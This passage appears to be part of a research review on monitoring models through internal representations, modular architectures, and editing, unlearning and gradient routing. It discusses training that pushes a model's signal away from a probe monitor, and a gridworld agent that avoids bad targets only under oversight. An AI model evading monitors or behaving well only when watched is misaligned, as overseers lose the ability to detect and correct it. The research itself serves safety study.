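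If one case in 1,000 were harmful, even with the 44% version only about 1% of alarms would be correct. This estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary use, because these harmless prompts were designed to look suspicious. But the monitors had been almost perfect on prompts similar to their training data, so good benchmark scores can greatly overstate how well a monitor avoids false alarms.

Separate processing matters more when something pushes the model to evade the monitor. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines training that can change the activations a probe scores. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a case with the monitored property above one without it, fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 training updates. A new linear probe recovered 0.84 to 0.86, so the information was still easy to read, but no longer where the old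 probe measured it. Moving the monitor to another layer would not have solved the problem, because the original probes also lost accuracy in many other layers.

If a model could not use a capability without the monitored part, it would have to lose the capability or rebuild it elsewhere to escape monitoring. Whether the capability needs that part depends on how the network processes information, and a successful probe does not establish this. In Gemma, the directions for sycophancy were easy to read, but removing them had little effect, so there is no reason to think the behaviour has to pass through them.

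### Designing a model to be monitored

Some models have parts that a monitor can watch with little computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work each expert did while four such models read a prompt. A linear detector trained on these measurements had an AUROC above 0.91 on types of harmful prompts that were not in its training data.

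The detector combined the workloads of many experts, so its success doesn't show that any one expert specialises in harm. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026), a small study of the model Mixtral, compared ten harmful prompts with ten harmless ones and found that the two groups shared most experts. An alarm tied to one ordinary expert would therefore usually give many false alarms.

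*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes training the parts to specialise. Watts and Sokol worry that companies mostly monitor models by reading their written reasoning, while newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do much more than earlier ones without writing any. In their design, shared layers called the commander process the input and send each token to a general module or to specialist modules for subjects such as virology or hacking. More shared layers then produce the output. The commander also contains labelled experts for skills such as deception, evading detection and long-term planning.

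The monitor would track which modules and experts each token uses. Watts and Sokol expect the most informative sign to be a combination, such as heavy use of the virology module together with the experts for deception and planning. The system could respond by disabling the module, restricting the model's tools or alerting staff.

To keep each capability in its own part of the model, developers would label the training data by capability and route it through the matching parts, while freezing the other parts or limiting what they learn. Watts and Sokol warn against ever penalising the model for setting off the monitor, because that could teach it to hide the signal the monitor detects.

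Combining signals could greatly improve specificity, but only if harmless work rarely produces the same combination. If 2% of harmless requests use the virology module, 5% use the strategic experts, and the two are independent, only 0.1% use both. If an alarm that requires both signals catches 90% of harmful requests, and one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 47% of alarms would be right. But some harmless work, such as planning a vaccine trial, takes both virology and long-term planning. If every harmless virology request also used the strategic experts, only about 4% of alarms would be right.

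The proposal also assumes that the capability stays in its module. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that it might leak into the shared layers, that later training might push it out of the module, and that a model might assemble a dangerous skill from harmless ones, such as general chemistry and planning. General-purpose features like those for addition make the last possibility plausible. Watts and Sokol haven't built or tested the architecture, but their paper lists five possible tests. One would penalise a model for using a labelled expert and check whether the skill disappears or moves elsewhere.

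No published study appears to have compared monitors on more and less modular versions of the same model. Lv and colleagues tested only ordinary mixture-of-experts models. Mishra and colleagues included three such models among their 15, but the models differed in many other ways, and they did not design the study to isolate the effect of modularity.

For a fair comparison, researchers would train two models on the same data, only one of them with designated modules, and give each the best monitor available. They would count how many harmful cases each monitor catches at the same false-alarm rate, first on familiar prompts, then on reworded ones, and again after further training that rewards the model for evading the monitor. The two models would also have to be about equally capable, since a weaker model might seem easier to monitor just because it can do less. Mixture-of-experts models trained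 for modularity would be good candidates for this test.

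## Does locating knowledge, or keeping it separate, make it easier to edit or remove?

Developers train most language models without separate modules for particular subjects. If a model learns a wrong fact, a private person's address or instructions for making a virus more dangerous, they have to correct or remove it after training. Editing replaces one answer with another. Unlearning aims to remove a whole body of knowledge, the forget set, and keep everything else, which researchers check on a retain set. Both can unintentionally damage other knowledge. The obvious way to limit the damage is to find where the model stores the unwanted knowledge and change only that part, as Bushnaq and colleagues did by hand for emoticons in a small model.

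### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this plan on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns Seattle a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the vectors for the subject lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but copy in the outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers from the clean run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

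tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

If copying in layers 4 to 8 brings Seattle back to 0.47, the effect is about 0.51, which suggests those layers carry much of the fact.

They mainly edited with ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP block's output matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer about the subject. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, because tracing effects averaged over many facts are largest in the early layers.

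Edits at layer 6 worked no better on the facts that tracing placed there, although they should have if location mattered. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at that layer and near zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures make the result look slightly more puzzling than it is, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods, for a second model, and for scores for whether an edit carries over to reworded prompts and leaves similar facts unchanged. It held even when the goal was to erase a fact, where knowing the fact's location should help most. Across all the methods and goals, tracing explained at most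 an extra 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that tracing finds the ones that happen to store it. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so a strong enough edit in one layer can outweigh the others' output. Suppose layers 16 to 20 push the answer towards "Spain" by 5 units in total. If an edit at layer 6 pushes it towards "Sweden" by 12, the model will answer "Sweden", although the layers that store "Spain" have not changed. The researchers still find this surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a transformer.

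They also argue that tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model runs, whereas editing requires knowing which weights to change so that the model gives another answer. In line with this, tracing was most informative for an artificial task in which the edited model had to give the right answer to the same noisy prompts that tracing uses. Even there, it explained only about 3% of the variation.

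If an edit can work by overriding the old fact, that fact may still be in the model. This hardly matters to someone correcting an outdated answer, but it defeats the purpose of removing dangerous knowledge.

### The relearning test

A relearning test checks whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. Researchers briefly fine-tune the model on a small part of what it was supposed to forget, then measure how much of the rest comes back. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), for example, each model unlearns a tenth of a dataset and then trains on a random tenth of that tenth. A model never before trained on the forgotten data gets the same fine-tuning, which shows how much a model would learn from the sample alone.

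Fine-tuning can teach a model a fact from scratch, so a relearning test should fine-tune on some of the forgotten facts and measure recovery on others. The two sets should also be independent. If every forgotten fact is that some athlete plays basketball, a model that relearns half of them can guess the other half without having kept any.

Standard unlearning methods often don't remove knowledge durably. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied a widely used one, negative preference optimization (NPO), to make a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn hazardous biology. The model then got 26% of multiple-choice questions on the subject right, about what guessing would give. Three passes of relearning raised this to 51%, and increasing the number of relearning examples to 60 raised it to 63%. With a modified version of NPO that trained the model to resist relearning, the score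 with 60 examples rose only to 36%.

One likely reason is that these methods barely change the stored knowledge. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running, but deleting the vectors directly did remove the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a study that similarly concluded that unlearning is about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training, because both mainly hide what a model knows.

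Passing a relearning test means little without a measure of side effects, because a model that has forgotten how to do almost everything would also pass. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point and adds that how far unlearning moves the weights is a poor guide to how well it will last. It argues that it matters more whether the changes fall on weights critical to the forgotten knowledge or on weights that the retained knowledge needs. On this view, location matters, even though causal tracing is a bad way to find it.

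### Changing the step that looks facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, also blame how researchers choose which components to edit. Earlier work had described how a model recalls a fact such as an athlete's sport. As the model reads the athlete's name, early MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLP blocks extract it and turn it into the next word. Causal tracing and attribution patching rank components by their effect on the output, so they tend to pick the extraction step. Editing that step leaves the sport in the residual stream, where other components may still extract it when the question is worded differently.

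Guo and colleagues looked for the lookup step in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by training probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations. The probes' accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, so they chose the MLP blocks in that range. A second dataset, CounterFact, has too many possible answers for such a probe, so they first identified the components that act directly on the answer, then traced back to the MLP blocks that supply them.

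They then fine-tuned only the chosen components to lose or replace the target facts while keeping other facts and still predicting ordinary text. The table shows the results of unlearning the sport of every basketball player in the dataset. Lower is better in the two middle columns. MMLU, a broad exam, is used here to measure side effects.

| Components trained | Still right, original wording | Still right, multiple choice | MMLU |
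|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 77% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20% | 85% | 61.1% |
| Fact-lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 11% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0% | 28% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching appears to work perfectly in the original question format, but not when the format changes. Training the lookup blocks generalised best and had slightly smaller side effects than training the whole model. But the multiple-choice questions always offered the same four sports, so random guessing would score 25%. A model that scores 11%, well below chance, has learned to avoid the answer "basketball", which is different from not knowing who plays it.

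Editing individual athletes is a stricter task, because the model can't succeed by avoiding one word. The researchers gave 16 or 64 athletes a new, false sport. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup blocks chose the new sport at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than models edited anywhere else. Probes also found less trace of the true sport in the activations of models with edited lookup blocks. When edits were guided by effects on the output, probes could still recover the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

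To test relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. About 20% of the forgotten information returned after the lookup edits, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. However, an appendix describes models edited without localisation, or in randomly chosen components, as "competitive" with the lookup edits on this test. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

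The study explains part of the puzzle that Hase and colleagues found, since causal tracing often points to the wrong step. It also gives good evidence that editing the lookup step helps a change carry over to new wordings. There is much weaker evidence that editing this step makes knowledge harder to relearn than training the whole model does.

### Planting knowledge in known weights

Neither study could check whether the locations it found were correct, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Two groups avoided this problem by planting their own facts in models.

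In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught facts about invented authors to two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They first taught each model the facts it should keep, updating all the weights. They then taught it the facts it should later forget, updating only a random 10% of its value vectors, the sets of weights through which individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream. Finally, they tried to make the model unlearn those facts by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

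The true location was no better. Across four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention, no difference came close to statistical significance (every p-value was above 0.3). The researchers suspected that these methods were too indirect because they train on the model's final output. So they also trained the MLP blocks to reproduce the blocks' outputs from before the model learned the unwanted facts. Changing the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as changing the right ones.

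In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people. The people formed six groups, and each group was assigned its own random 5% of the available weights, the only ones that training on its details could change. With 1% or 2%, the models didn't memorise enough. The details of three groups were to be forgotten and those of the other three kept, so the two sets went into different weights. Training on ordinary text continued to change all of these weights.

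Because the locations are known, LACUNA can score how well an unlearning method targets them. The score is roughly the chance that the method changes a random weight from the forget groups more than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 means no targeting and 1 means perfect targeting. The researchers tried several ways of measuring the change and reported each method's best result. The table shows the larger model's results for email addresses. AlphaEdit and MemFlex try to locate knowledge before changing it, while SimNPO, a variant of NPO, does not. The oracle is a simple gradient method restricted to the correct weights.

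| | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting score | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.911 |
| Forget set: tokens still right | 37.1% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Retain set: tokens still right | 69.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change in MMLU (points) | +0.2 | −1.5 | −28.8 | −1.5 |

For every type of detail, the existing methods targeted the right weights no better than chance, or only barely better. The oracle was given the answer, so its score doesn't show that it can find the right weights. SimNPO erased most of the addresses but severely damaged the 7-billion-parameter model's general knowledge. The damage was far smaller in the 1-billion-parameter model.

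MemFlex matched the oracle on forgetting, retention and MMLU without finding the right weights. The two differed when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the details of other invented people, then repeatedly questioned the models about 100 people they were supposed to have forgotten. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. But SimNPO leaked about as few phone and licence numbers as the oracle, so precise targeting is evidently not the only way to resist this test.

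LACUNA also doesn't show how much of the oracle's success is due to location. The oracle differs from the other methods in both its training goal and the weights it may change, and the study did not run the same simple method on the wrong weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found no benefit from location.

The two experiments may conflict because the vectors chosen in the models with invented authors also held knowledge that the model had to keep, while in LACUNA that knowledge was in other weights. Knowing where a fact is may help much less if the same weights hold other knowledge worth keeping. The tests also differed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues mainly measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention and did not focus on whether the facts would come back.

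### Shared directions and why knowledge returns

Overlap with other knowledge could also explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous biology texts and found the directions along which they varied most. The strongest corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and even to words like "the". Just 50 of these directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text. Dangerous specifics, such as a particular laboratory technique, corresponded to weaker directions.

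Standard unlearning methods put between 33% and 41% of their weight change into the top 50 of the directions the researchers analysed, and fine-tuning to restore the knowledge put 34% there. Unlearning therefore damages directions that harmless text also uses, and relearning repairs those same directions.

RepSelect weakens the strongest directions before it changes any weights. For an activation a, it computes

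a′ = a − Σ_i (1 − λ_min/λ_i)(a · v_i)v_i

Here v_i is one of the 512 strongest directions, λ_i is its strength, and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of them. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its share of the update, while directions outside the 512 are unaffected. The method scales the training signal that flows back from the output in the same way.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models and five datasets, stopping each method once it had changed the model's behavior on ordinary text by a fixed small amount. After relearning, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best alternative. On hazardous biology, Llama's average per-token probability of the right answer was 0.017 after unlearning with RepSelect and only 0.033 after relearning.

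The ratios are so large partly because the alternatives achieved almost nothing within the limit on side effects. RepSelect's own effect was sometimes modest. For replies that encourage animal abuse, it lowered the probability of each token by only about 13% after relearning. The researchers point out that this compounds to a 99.9% reduction over a 50-token answer, but that figure applies to one exact wording, and a harmful reply can be worded in many ways.

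Still, the biology result suggests that even an ordinary model stores some dangerous details apart from the general knowledge around them. An unlearning method can use that separation even if no one has identified which neurons or layers produce it.

### Changing how entangled the model is

RepSelect is a new algorithm for existing models, so its success isn't direct evidence that knowledge would be easier to remove from a less entangled model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and the unlearning algorithms the same. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia, then tried to make each one unlearn biology.

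To control entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking (SGTM), which reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Articles on biology update only the reserved weights. SGTM switches off the reserved part for a random tenth of the other articles, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. The remaining articles update all the weights as usual. Developers can use SGTM to confine a capability and then delete it, but Wybitul and colleagues left the reserved part in place and ran the unlearning algorithms without any information about it.

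The six models were trained with SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The researchers averaged the final layer's activations over each of 1,024 passages and measured how far the biology passages were from the others. Entanglement fell on all three of their measures as the share of training with SGTM rose, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

They compared the damage to other subjects at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology:

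| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage in the least entangled models, compared with the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Raises the loss on biology while training on other subjects | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | Pushes activations on biology towards random directions | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | Trains on other subjects while moving the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times lower |

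The WGA result is the clearest, because the models fell into the same two groups by damage as by entanglement. For WDR, the error ranges overlapped. With RMU, there was so little damage to begin with that a fourfold reduction in it is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the least entangled models although it was much more entangled.

Subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, are a harder test because unlearning usually harms knowledge of them more, and the algorithms did not protect that knowledge by training on it. WGA again did about a quarter as much damage in the less entangled models as in the more entangled ones. WDR also did less damage in the less entangled models, though the error ranges overlapped, and RMU showed no clear pattern.

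Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because SGTM alters the whole training procedure and may affect other properties of the model. As a control, they also measured entanglement between the subjects close to biology and the remaining subjects. It should have stayed the same, but it fell by a quarter to a third as much as entanglement between biology and the remaining subjects. They suspect the reason is that articles on medicine and chemistry contain unlabelled biology.

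SGTM also concentrates biology in a few weights, so the knowledge became both more localised and less entangled, and the experiment doesn't show which change helped. The entanglement measures cover only what the final layer stores, so they don't show whether the models also processed biology separately. Without a relearning test, it is also unclear whether biology was easier to remove from the less entangled models or just easier to suppress. Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence so far that a model's structure affects how much damage unlearning does.

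### A limit on clean erasure

If entanglement causes damage, some knowledge may be too entangled for any method to remove without harming other knowledge. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive such a limit for diffusion models, which generate images from text. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop drawing horses. A gentle method may work when the prompt contains the word "horse" but fail when the prompt is "a jockey at the racetrack". A more thorough method may also leave the model unable to draw a donkey.

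Wang and colleagues treat a concept as a region of activation space at one layer, made up of the activations that lead to pictures of it. The overlap κ is the share of the target's region that also belongs to other concepts, after widening every region by a small radius. The leakage ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target. The displacement γ is the average distance by which the erasure moves the activations for other concepts. The bound is

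γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

where L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of movement in the activations.

If a prompt always produces a horse, lowering that probability from 1 to ε requires moving the prompt's activation by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, their activations have to move too, by at least κ/L for complete erasure (ε = 0). The estimated overlap κ is 0.81 for horse and 0.27 for castle, so if L is the same for both, the minimum displacement of other concepts is three times as large for horse. The actual displacement can be well above the minimum in either case.

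The proof assumes that L is finite, meaning that moving an activation slightly never changes the picture abruptly. It also assumes that effective erasure moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance. That includes activations from prompts about donkeys that fall in the horse region, so this assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. An edit that also used information from elsewhere in the network, such as the word "donkey" in the prompt, might move the horse activations but not the donkey ones.

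Inferring average displacement from overlap also requires that at least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts fall in the overlap. This is plausible for concepts close to "horse" but much less so for everything else the model can draw. Displacement is also only an indirect measure of damage, since activations might move without making the picture worse.

The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off than for the claim that it is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. Averaged over the target concepts, no method both suppressed the target on more than 90% of prompts that named it and preserved more than 80% of the model's ability to draw neighbouring concepts. STEREO suppressed 99.8% and preserved 18%, while UCE suppressed 80.6% and preserved 88.6%.

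Damage also tended to grow with overlap. Under STEREO, the model kept 32% of its ability to draw the neighbours of castle, but only 2% of its ability to draw those of dog, which has an overlap of 0.89. The trend was much weaker for five more concepts and four methods, where average preservation fell from 65% to 59% as overlap rose.

Estimates of the overlap depend on when it is measured. The estimate for castle rises from 0.27 to 0.77 if it is taken earlier in the image-generation process. The ranking of concepts stays about the same, though, so the estimates could still give developers a rough warning, before they erase anything, of which concepts will cause the most trouble. Wang and colleagues tested only objects, so it is not known whether harmful content overlaps with similar harmless content as much as horses do with donkeys.

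## Can training confine a chosen capability to a removable module?

Ordinary training lets every text change every weight, which is one reason knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. If developers know in advance what they may have to remove, they can leave the relevant texts out of the training data. Researchers usually treat this data filtering as the gold standard, because fine-tuning can't revive knowledge that a model never had. But a vaccine laboratory may need knowledge that the public version of the model should lack, and serving both the laboratory and the public would mean training two models from scratch. Filtering also fails if developers miss too many of the relevant texts.

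Another option is to train one model on everything while controlling which weights learn from which texts.

### One training step

In ordinary training, a network makes predictions about a batch of text (the forward pass). The backward pass then works back through the network from the prediction error, computing a gradient for each weight that determines how the weight changes. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking some of these gradients depending on the kind of text, so that chosen texts change only chosen weights.

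The rules are easiest to follow in selective gradient masking (SGTM), an improved version that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Suppose developers reserve a few neurons and attention heads as a biology module:

| Batch | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | General weights and module | Module only |
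| Labelled as general | General weights only | General weights only |
| No label | General weights and module | General weights and module |

In an example with invented numbers, a general weight s and a module weight m both respond to the same biological cue. The prediction is s + m, and the correct value is 1. Both weights start at 0, and each update moves a weight by half the error. An ordinary training step on a biology text would raise both to 0.5. Gradient routing updates only m on biology texts, so m rises to 0.5, then 0.75, 0.875 and so on, while s stays at 0. The module is off during training on general texts, so the general weights learn to work without it. Setting m to zero after training deletes what the model learned from the biology texts.

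### Absorption

Now suppose m has reached 0.9 when the network trains on an unlabelled biology text. The prediction is off by 0.1, so both weights rise by 0.05, and deleting the module leaves s at 0.05. If the developers had filtered out the labelled texts instead, there would be no module, and the same unlabelled text would raise s from 0 to 0.5. Cloud and colleagues use the term absorption for this effect, in which the rest of the network learns little from a kind of text that the module already predicts well.

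Researchers tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to the model, routed the training updates from selected words in the forest stories to those neurons, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the damage. When some of the forest stories lacked labels, this left the model worse at predicting forest stories than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. It also made the model worse at other stories. When every forest story had a label, filtering was the most robust method, and gradient routing did no better than the unlearning method RMU after correcting for the general decline.

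Absorption depends on the module being active when the model trains on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design in which each text passes through only one of several expert MLP blocks. Unlabelled forest stories went through the general expert, so that expert learned them. Deleting the forest expert made the model worse at forest stories only if every forest story had been labelled.

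The effect can also extend to related topics. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, and that dimension also came to align with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models tend to represent related words along similar directions anyway.

A test on a 700-million-parameter model had messier results. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary text. The damage became selective only after the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary text and then retrained it on two biology examples. The increases were then 0.18 on hazardous biology texts and 0.03 on ordinary text.

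### An agent that knows when it is watched

Labels are often scarce when people have to judge what an AI agent did. Cloud and colleagues built a small version of this problem, in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid with a diamond and a ghost. It should go to the diamond, but only a fraction of training episodes are labeled with which of the two it reached. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only there.

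An agent trained in the obvious way lost a point for reaching a ghost under oversight and gained one for reaching any other target, including a ghost without oversight. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and seek out nearby ghosts without it. Training only on the labelled episodes also failed, even when it went on for a long time.

The routed network had a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that mixed their outputs. When an episode had a label, only the matching expert and the gate learned from it. Otherwise the whole network learned as usual. After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert. It performed fairly well when 1% of episodes had labels, and with 5% it matched the other methods at 30%.

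This approach never penalises ghost-seeking, so it gives the agent no reason to hide it. But the approach worked because the diamond expert could act sensibly by itself, and Cloud and colleagues warn that this won't be true in general.

### Wrong and missing labels

Labelling the data for a large model is hard. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

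Shilov and colleagues developed SGTM to handle such errors better. The original method blocks gradients at the activations, which also keeps them from reaching earlier layers and so changes how other weights learn. It still lets the restricted text alter one of the matrices in each MLP block. For that text, SGTM calculates every gradient as usual and then discards those for the general weights.

In their first test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. SGTM removed more Spanish and did less damage to English than the original method, whatever share of the Spanish text lacked labels. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After the module was removed, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1%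 of the unlabelled text had leaked into the general weights. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues tested whether absorption was responsible by giving a trained model Spanish text without blocking any gradients. Relative to the size of the weights, the module received much larger updates than the general weights did. But the general weights' updates were about as large for Spanish as for English, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

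In the second test, the researchers used SGTM to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where the labels contained real errors. They compared it with a weak filter, which left out articles on biology, and a strict one, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on general subjects, the SGTM model did worse on biology than either filtered model. It also did better on the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. SGTM needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

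The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it knew as much biology as an ordinary model. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models 92 million each. SGTM therefore withstood seven times as much biology fine-tuning as RMU, but no more than strict filtering.

### Five models from one training run

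Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several modules in one model. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons to every MLP block for each sensitive category. With K categories, the output of a block is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + … + m_K E_K(h_in)

Here E_core is the general part of the block, which is always on, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. On a virology text, the model uses the core and the virology module. Training on that text always updates the module, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. On a general text, the model uses the core and sometimes a random module, so that the core works well whichever modules are on.

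The researchers report performance as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (ordinary training needed to reach this model's loss) / (ordinary training needed to reach the ordinary model's final loss)

If an ordinary model needed 6,000 of its 10,000 training steps to predict virology as well as the modified model does, the ratio is 0.6. If loss fell with the tenth root of training time, for example, the modified model's loss would be only 5% higher than the ordinary model's final loss, so a ratio of 0.6 does not mean that 40% of the knowledge is gone.

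The first experiment used 26-million-parameter models and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which got their own modules. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt. For filtering, they trained a separate model for each combination of topics. For LoRA, they trained a model on the general topics, froze it, and trained an adapter for each of the other four. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The table shows compute ratios, and lower is better in the last two columns.

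| | General topics | Special topics kept | Special topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column. LoRA's scores on removed topics are low partly because its model is weaker overall. Even filtered models score 0.78 on topics left out of their training data, because a story about aliens has a lot in common with other stories. In one example, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. The GRAM model continued the story with a small alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots in the fields when it was off.

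Developers can trade separation for performance by letting the special texts change the general weights some of the time. When these texts never changed the general weights, the ratios were 0.90 for general topics, 0.88 for special topics that were kept and 0.69 for those that were removed. When they always did, the ratios were 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Sharing the general weights helps the model learn, as research on multi-task learning would predict, but it makes removal less complete.

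The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four domains had their own modules: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each made up about 0.25% of the data. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, on both what it kept and what it removed. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed domain, GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted relearning well, while MaxEnt's unlearning was mostly undone. They expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the capability even from a filtered model.

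Filtering needs five training runs to produce these five versions, while GRAM needs one. Switching four modules on or off independently gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. The reported tests cover the core alone, the core with each single module, and the core with all four. Virology performance was just as good with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although the model had never trained with more than one module active. Adding several LoRA adapters together made performance worse in every category.

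### When LoRA does just as well

LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment and in models of every size. It is also simpler, because developers can train an ordinary model on filtered data and add the sensitive subjects later. Roland and colleagues point out that their setting suits LoRA, since each adapter has little to learn. With more data per domain, an adapter might lack the capacity to learn it all.

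The modules' architecture makes little difference. Results barely changed when the researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, or when they replaced the LoRA method's adapters with small MLPs. The results depend on whether training includes the special subjects from the start or adds them afterwards.

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when half of the training data had no labels. In 400-million-parameter models, its ratio on removed domains was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, though its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. But the labels were missing at random, so developers could probably have trained a classifier on the labelled half and used it to filter much of the rest. In practice, the unlabelled texts are likely to be the hardest to recognise, and Roland and colleagues list this case as an open question.

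### Larger models

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. For GRAM, LoRA and filtering, the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew, while performance on general text stayed close to that of the ordinary model. Their explanation is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more domain-specific features. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

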